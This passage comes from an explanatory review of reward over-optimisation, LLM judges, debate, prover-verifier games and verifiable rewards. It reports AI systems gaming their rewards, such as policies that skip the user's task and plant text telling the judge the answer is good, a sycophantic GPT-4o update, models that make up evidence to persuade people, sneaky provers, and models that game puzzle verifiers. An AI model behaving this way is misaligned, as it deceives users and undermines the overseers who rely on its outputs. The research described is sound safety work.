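$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)}\right]$$

It is zero before any optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling brings it to $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the first of these curves for best-of-$n$ sampling and the second for reinforcement learning:

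$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Beyond that point, the chosen answers are worse than answers picked at random. The second curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls too. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score can't see the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

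Simple noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy's. So the proxies' errors must have had some other pattern. For example, the proxies might have rewarded a feature that good answers have in moderation but that ruins them in excess.

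A penalty on the KL divergence is a common safeguard, but in these experiments it worked much like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

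More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed an idealised case in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that a 70-billion-parameter reward model had labelled. The peak gain grew about as the formula predicts. If the peak were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by 40 per cent, and doubling the peak reached with 600 comparisons would take $600^4$, or about 130 billion. For the smallest proxies, a formula with plain $\log M$ fitted equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger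 than the evidence for its exact form. They tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but didn't train a policy or use human preferences.

Both sets of experiments use the gold model's scores as the ground truth. They measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so they can't detect a bias in the gold model itself. If the gold model gave higher scores to flattering answers, a policy that learned to flatter would register as an improvement.

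### A policy that misled three judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with language models as judges, then read what the policies had written. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that reasons at length before it answers, graded responses to everyday instructions from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its grades. Some of these small judges graded immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had also been trained to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models for up to 1,200 steps to earn high grades from each small judge.

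The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and how the gold judge graded the policies trained with those small judges.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls sharply after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls sharply after a peak |
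| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers didn't predict what would happen in training. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but policies still learned to exploit it in ways that the gold judge marked down. Larger judges delayed this exploitation, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The policies trained on these judges eventually received almost the highest possible grades from them, regardless of the gold judge's grades.

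The high grades in the last two rows do not establish that the reasoning judges succeeded. The gold judge's grades had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggested that the policies had discovered a new strategy. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs of one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B on the 4B reasoning judge. Every output avoided the user's task, invented a justification for doing so, and included text aimed at the judge that claimed the response was good. The gold judge accepted the justification and gave high grades, even though its instructions already warned against manipulative outputs. Several rewrites of those instructions to counter this strategy also failed.

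The strategy also worked on a third judge, GPT-4.1, which compared each response with one from a baseline model on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On the creative-writing tasks, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3, both far stronger models. On the harder general tasks it scored only 39.1 per cent. Another policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the hard tasks. Its outputs included requirements that the user had never stated but that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request.

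Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good when the policy that wrote it was trained to please one of them. These outputs would have passed the transfer test, which measures whether an argument also persuades other judges. The three judges differed in size and instructions, and one compared answers instead of grading them, but they weren't independent. The small judge had learned to reason from the gold judge, and OpenAI had developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Anyone who looked for the requested story or essay in the output would have seen that it was missing.

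The shared reasoning may explain why the strategy transferred. A judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning has probably copied its weaknesses too, so a trick that fools one is likely to fool the other. Consistent with this, policies trained on a judge without reasoning found tricks that worked only on that judge, and tricks learned from reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning didn't transfer either. Policies trained on judges that reasoned more briefly also got lower scores from the gold judge. Imitating a flawed judge more closely can therefore hide over-optimisation, because it removes the gap between the two judges' scores that would otherwise reveal it.

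The two other starting models did worse on Arena-Hard-V2 than Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers attribute to differences between the models. The researchers report no human verdicts on the outputs, and stronger judges than GPT-4.1 might notice the strategy.

### What happens when developers penalise one cue

Correcting a reward model for a known cue had mixed effects on fixed answers, and training adds a further difficulty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on a Skywork reward model with a penalty on length:

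$$\tilde r(q,a)=r(q,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } a}{100}$$

The researchers trained the model with no penalty ($\lambda=0$) and with penalties of 4 and 8 meant to shorten its answers, running the training four times for each setting. The penalty did shorten answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

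Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. In their explanation, the reward model responds to both length and confidence, so when length no longer raises the reward, training puts more pressure on the other cues. The tests on fixed answers did show that Skywork reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But the length penalty may also have discouraged hedging directly. The hedging phrase used in those tests takes about a dozen tokens, which lowers the reward by about half a point at $\lambda=4$ and a full point at $\lambda=8$. A policy that had to save words might drop such phrases even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by exempting expressions of doubt from the token count.

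A correction can turn out in several ways, depending on what happens to the true quality of the policy's answers and to the biases that the correction didn't target:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

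If factual accuracy is a fair measure of quality, the length penalty led to harmful substitution. A user who mostly wanted short answers might not consider the substitution harmful.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on the answers a policy writes after training on the corrected reward, which may not resemble those in the fixed set. Two corrected reward models could give every benchmark answer the same score and still lead to different policies. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed and not replaced.

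They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring how length, confidence and sycophancy change along with correctness. Best-of-$n$ sampling is enough for this, so developers don't need to do a full training run each time. The method can only reveal shifts in features that someone has chosen to measure. A policy like the one that misled three judges could have passed a check of length and politeness.

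Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length also failed to fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In their experiments, smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

### People as the judge

The policies described so far learned to please models, and a person might see through them at once. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to write programs and another to answer questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset used in many debate experiments. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Its reward came from either a general reward model trained on users' preferences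 between chatbots or one trained on human evaluations of such arguments.

In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests, so the experimenters rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

Forty-five people then evaluated outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each story question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

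| | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. With the specialised reward model, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0 per cent of the earlier answers and 65.1 per cent of the later ones. People also accepted wrong programs more often after training, by 18.3 points. The models that answered questions about stories had learned to pick convenient evidence or make it up. The programming model wrote partly wrong code that was harder to read and passed the tests people tended to write.

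Wen and colleagues present this as an unintended result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the published code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the stories. The policy therefore couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reward it for being right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the policy answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

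They then repeated the training for the general reward model, using a newer language model, giving both the policy and the reward model full stories, and making some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

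This replication covers one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators. It doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the original training, but it changes what we can infer from that finding, because the original policies learned to persuade in a situation where being right couldn't increase their reward. Developers of an ordinary system would treat missing stories as a fault and fix it. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author replied that the reward model's limited information was deliberate, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either. Something similar could happen without any fault in the code if a task is too hard for either the policy or the judge to tell which answers are right. The programming evidence is less affected, although the code there also cut off about 30 per cent of the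 problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that it has done so in deployed systems, where the signal came from users instead of paid annotators. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

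OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. This account is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Still, it shows how a cue that pleases most users can go undetected in a trial that measures whether users like the model.

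### Training with an opponent

Debate is supposed to make such cues less effective by rewarding an opponent for exposing them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B to win debates against itself and another to persuade a judge as a lone consultant. Each argued for an assigned answer to a question about a story that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time. In each debate, both sides wrote an opening speech, read the other's, and wrote a second. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected final confidence in that side, so nobody had to supply the right answers.

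Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the consultant's success rate rose from 36 per cent to about half. Only debate training made the judge more accurate, by 4 percentage points. Radhakrishnan had tried to train debaters in 2023 and found no such gain.

By the end of training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer, though with much variation, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from the first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both models on GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained as a judge. The correlation between success with the original judge and success with GPT-4o was 0.98 across versions of the debater and 0.51 across versions of the consultant. The consultant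 had apparently learned more cues specific to its judge. High transfer between judges would by itself be weak evidence that the debater's arguments were sound, but the increase in verified quotations and the gain in accuracy also support that conclusion.

Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with a single consultant, 75 per cent when it read two consultants arguing separately for opposite answers, and 77 per cent after a debate. Debates with only one speech per side, which leave no room for rebuttal, did as well as those with two. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge the case for both answers, which also revealed more of the hidden story.

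Later work partly confirms that debate training helps, on a task where nothing was hidden. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received the judge's verdict as its reward. In the debate, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If a fraction $r$ of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of $r$ and the critic $1-r$. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

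The baseline followed the familiar curve, with reward rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the baseline and 77.3 for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2-point gain, because developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would help to settle this.

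These results also depended on a limit on the length of criticisms. When critics could write as much as they liked, their criticisms grew longer until they won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then penalised criticisms of more than 150 words. They think that without such measures, debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default. Kenton and colleagues report that in concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit addresses one bias that the developers had already noticed, and it can also prevent a critic from explaining a real error that needs more than 150 words.

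## Training models to give answers that can be checked

The critic that wrote long criticisms won because the judge favoured length. Developers can reduce the influence of such cues by rewarding models only for support that a person or a program can confirm. These checks range in strictness from a language model applying a list of criteria to a computer verifying each step of a formal proof.

### Scoring an answer item by item

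A rubric lists what a good answer to a question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and turned it into a rubric, with 7.5 items on average. It labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then decided which items an answer satisfied, and the reward was

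$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_j$ were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 units. The reference answer recommends only about 150 units at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The two essential items in the rubric are applying the formula and recommending about 150 units. Three important items cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. The rubric also has one optional item and one pitfall.

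These weights add up to 5.3. An answer that says only "about 150 units" satisfies one essential item and earns $1.0/5.3$, or 19 per cent. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and then recommends all 780 units earns $1.7/5.3$, or 32 per cent. The dangerous answer therefore scores higher, even though every item in the rubric is reasonable. (Neither answer mentions the risk of overcorrection, so the pitfall treats them alike.)

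Gunjal and colleagues explain that pitfalls are phrased so that a good answer satisfies them. But the published pitfall for this question reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. Taken literally, this item, which has a weight of 0.9, rewards an answer for leaving out the warning. A judge might guess the intended meaning, but the verdict would then depend on that guess.

Even well-written rubric items need a judge. A program could look for the number 150, but a judge has to decide whether an answer explains why the first dose should be partial. A confident sentence with the right vocabulary might pass without explaining it. Like debate, a rubric gives the judge smaller questions, but it provides no opponent to point out a bad answer to one of them.

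Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and then gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which restored some of the judge's discretion. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, training on these ratings raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rubrics written for each question did better than one list of general criteria used for every question.

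GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers on HealthBench, so some of the 31 per cent may come from cues that lead it to give higher grades. The gain on the science test is harder to explain this way, because each question has one correct option.

Much of the benefit also seems to come from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, models trained on plain ratings scored 23.9 per cent. Showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, raised this to 31.7. Rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9, rubrics written by people 34.8, and rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer 32.0. A judge seems to need something reliable to compare the answer with, and a list of criteria works somewhat better than a reference answer alone. In a related test, removing the labels changed the score from 37.2 to 38.8, so the weights mattered little.

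### A game between a prover and a verifier

Instead of specifying what the judge should look for with a rubric, developers can use a prover-verifier game, in which the judge learns how to check answers and another model learns to write answers that pass the check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. The judge, called the verifier, earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The other model, called the prover, is more powerful and earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even when the correct answer is no.

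In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar-looking spot, and the verifier looked and answered no. Verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

Anil and colleagues take their two requirements from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can get it to accept every true claim, and sound if no prover can get it to accept a false one. They prove that whether training can be expected to produce such a verifier depends on the order in which the prover and verifier commit to their strategies.

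Suppose half of the images contain a plus sign, the verifier can't find it unaided, and the prover commits to a strategy first. The prover's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the verifier answers yes. If the prover's messages reveal which images contain a plus sign, the verifier sets $p$ to 1 for those images and 0 for the others, which makes the prover's loss on the others infinite. If the prover sends the same message for every image, the verifier's best choice is $p=0.5$, and the prover's loss is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by giving the verifier no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda technique of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true.

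If the verifier first commits to looking at whatever spot the prover names, the prover gains by naming the right one. Anil and colleagues show that when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. When both commit at the same time, there are also useless equilibria. In one, the verifier ignores the prover, so the prover has no reason to send anything informative.

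### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the game at OpenAI with language models and school mathematics. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, and used a small model as a stand-in for people. In their main experiment, training the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. Each round had three steps:

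1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, in the same way as a reward model. The experimenters knew the right answer to every problem.
2. The prover learned to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would score highly, and in the sneaky role incorrect ones that the verifier would score highly.
3. The experimenters added solutions from the new prover to the verifier's training data. Both models then went back to their original weights for the next round.

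If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role, the prover's reward was

$$R=\begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ if the solution matches the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and $-1$ otherwise. A helpful prover is therefore penalised most for a convincing but incorrect solution.

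The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one answers a question about glasses of lemonade with speculation about the seller's relatives. A later one calculates how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It sets out every step neatly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concludes that the flatmates must buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

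The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round, the provers generally needed more training to succeed against later verifiers. Verifiers ten times larger than the main one resisted every attack after the first round, although the attacks were limited to 8,000 training steps.

### Checking against the clock

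Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people could check the solutions. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They dropped four people who did no better than guessing, and collected almost 16,000 judgements in all. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model.

Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check. They grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on less optimised ones. When the models were trained with the game, people checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, people checked these solutions about as well as those from the original model,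 although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

The prover trained to write explanations that a small model could follow still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax, and they suspect that their set-up exaggerates it. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so the need to be easy to follow may have limited how it could reason. They also compared the prover with a model that had trained long enough to become hard to read, and an earlier version of that model might have offered a better balance between correctness and legibility.

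*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* first trains one model to find correct answers, then trains a second model, the translator, to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The rewritten solution may not describe how the first model found the answer, but this doesn't matter for checking, because a sound argument supports its conclusion whether or not anyone reasoned that way.

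### One small verifier as the judge

A solution that a small verifier accepts could still contain cues that work only on that verifier. This is roughly what happened when the verifier was ten times smaller than the main one. The prover filled its solutions with sentences about introducing "useful notations" and then did the arithmetic wrong. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were usually correct but people found them hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either result. But the results suggest that people can follow what convinces a verifier only if the verifier is a suitable size, and finding that size required testing people.

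The verifier can also learn to recognise whether a solution was written to be helpful or sneaky. Most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones were not, so any difference in style between the two predicts correctness in the verifier's training data. By the end of the first round, a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly. In the last round it did little better than chance, so style alone no longer indicated which solutions were correct. With another version of the reward, which counted convincingness only if the solution suited its role, the two styles stayed easy to distinguish and the verifier didn't improve steadily.

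The results with human checkers are the best evidence that the game produced more than cues that work on one small model. People took no part in the training, yet their accuracy rose along with the verifier's, so the helpful solutions passed the transfer test. The alternative explanation is that the verifier, which was first trained on solutions written the way people normally write out mathematics, kept the prover close to that style. A familiar layout makes any solution quicker to check, but it doesn't make an expert deceiver easier to catch.

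Kirchner and colleagues tested people on solutions written to fool them only in a pilot study, in which ten people judged sneaky solutions from the earliest round to the latest over a month. The participants' accuracy fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results, but we would expect a decline if people and the small verifier overlook the same kinds of mistake. The transfer that makes helpful solutions easier for people to check may also make sneaky solutions harder for them to catch. Developers would deploy only the helpful prover, but its incorrect solutions in the main test were honest errors, so we can infer little from that test about how well people would judge solutions from a model that had learned to deceive.

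The game also needs problems with known answers, because the experimenters must know which solutions are correct to train the verifier and to determine which solutions suit the prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues trained on one kind of problem, and it remains untested whether models trained this way also write checkable solutions to questions without known answers.

### Asking questions of the prover

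A verifier that can ask questions can check more claims than one that only reads a proof. In a standard example from complexity theory, a prover tries to convince a verifier that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the probability of twenty correct guesses in a row is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The verifier doesn't have to understand why the networks differ, and only the prover's answers affect the result.

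Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extend prover-verifier games with a framework for exchanges between a trusted, limited verifier and one or more untrusted provers, all of them neural networks. They propose several new protocols and test them on a simple version of the network problem and on checking computer code with language models.

The verifiers in these games learn how to check, so they can learn to check badly. In *Models that prove their own correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum avoid this. As Kirchner and colleagues describe it, they trained language models as provers against a verifier that people had defined by hand. A hand-written verifier can come with a mathematical guarantee of soundness. Suppose a model claims that 6 is the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30, and supplies the equation

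$$6=3\times30-1\times84$$

The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right-hand side, 6, so no number larger than 6 can divide both. No training could produce a false claim that passes this check. But someone had to know the theorem behind the check, and few questions have such a theorem.

### Rewards from a program

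Developers can apply the same idea more broadly if they accept a weaker guarantee. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program decides whether an answer earns reward, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. A confident tone has no effect on the reward when the program only compares two numbers. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is equivalent to using a rubric with one item that needs no judge. It has become a leading method for training models to reason.

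A program that checks answers tests only what it was written to test, so an answer can pass without doing what the task required. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains, some travelling east and some west. The task was to find a rule that explains the difference, such as that eastbound trains have a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A program that looks only at the examples accepts this list, even though it gives no rule. A stricter program also tests the answer after changing the trains' names, so a real rule still works but the list fails.

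GPT-5 nano passed the weaker check in this way on 368 puzzles, and GPT-5 on only four. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule about 3 per cent of the time but passed the weaker check about 77 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini never used a list when set to think briefly, but used one on more than 80 puzzles when set to think for longer. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues believe were not trained with verifiable rewards, never used one.

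That comparison can't establish the cause, because OpenAI's models differ from the others in many ways and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained them. Some models that did have this training, including a version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, also produced no lists. Better evidence comes from training the same 7-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the program that checked its answers and set the reward. With the weaker program, the model's reward rose until it was about 3.5 points, out of a possible 10, above what the stricter program would have given. With the stricter program, the rewards from the two programs stayed close. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

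A list of trains acts like a judge-specific cue for the weaker program, although it wouldn't persuade a person, who would see at once that it isn't a rule. Changing the names exposes the list much as a swap test would.

Researchers disagree about how much harm imperfect verifiers do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training works despite a verifier's mistakes, even with 20 per cent noise, and any cheating was already present in the original model. In the other, training amplifies a few examples of cheating until cheating is common. The kind of mistake probably explains part of the disagreement, since a model can learn to exploit a verifier's systematic mistakes but not its random ones.

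Developers can't find such mistakes by looking at the rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers. The record shows only that the program accepted an answer, not whether it was right to. Someone has to inspect some of the answers independently. The paper proposes using such audits to correct the direction of training, and reports that this reduced cheating in a simple simulation. Developers can also test the program before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) feeds verifiers many unusual inputs to find out what they wrongly accept.

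Other remedies bring back a judge. Suppose a user asks for a polite letter of complaint in under 100 words. A program can count the words, but it would accept 90 words of nonsense. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier methods that add a reward model, or a language model that checks whether the answer does what the user wanted. In mathematics, a program that compares final answers also accepts a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that some developers add rubric items that penalise faulty steps. The program and the judge each catch some errors that the other misses, but a model can again earn reward by using cues that sway the judge.

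### What a proof checker guarantees

No step in a formal proof depends on a judge's opinion. In Lean, the language in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised their debate theorem, an author writes a statement and then a proof in which each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, and anyone who runs it gets the same result. Readers need only trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine, and confirm that the author hasn't added an axiom just to make the proof work. They don't have to trust the author or be able to follow the argument.

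The reader still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because this makes many proofs simpler. A valid Lean proof that a function always returns the sum of a list divided by its length therefore implies that the function returns 0 for an empty list. If the documentation requires `None` in that case, as it did for the `average` function, the function is wrong despite the proof. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers.

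Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. A statement about whole numbers may fit on one line while its proof runs to thousands. Statements in newer fields are harder to read, because they may depend on dozens of definitions that few people have read. Who writes the statement also matters. If people write it before the model starts, the model can earn reward only by proving it. If the model translates an ordinary question into Lean and earns reward for any accepted proof, training favours translations that are easy to prove, and someone has to judge whether each translation matches the question.

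### Seven hundred manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announces Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more. OpenAI acknowledges that the rest may contain errors.

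A reader can check a manuscript that has a complete Lean proof by running the checker and studying the statement. Without such a proof, the reader has to follow the argument or rely on someone who can. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says this review can take months or years for major results. The manuscripts include several claimed results of this kind, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

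The number of problems also makes review harder. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,600. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones accepts 580 proofs, of which 180, or 31 per cent, are wrong. The share is this high because the model writes nine times as many wrong proofs as correct ones. A proof checker would reject all the wrong proofs, provided that the statements are faithful.

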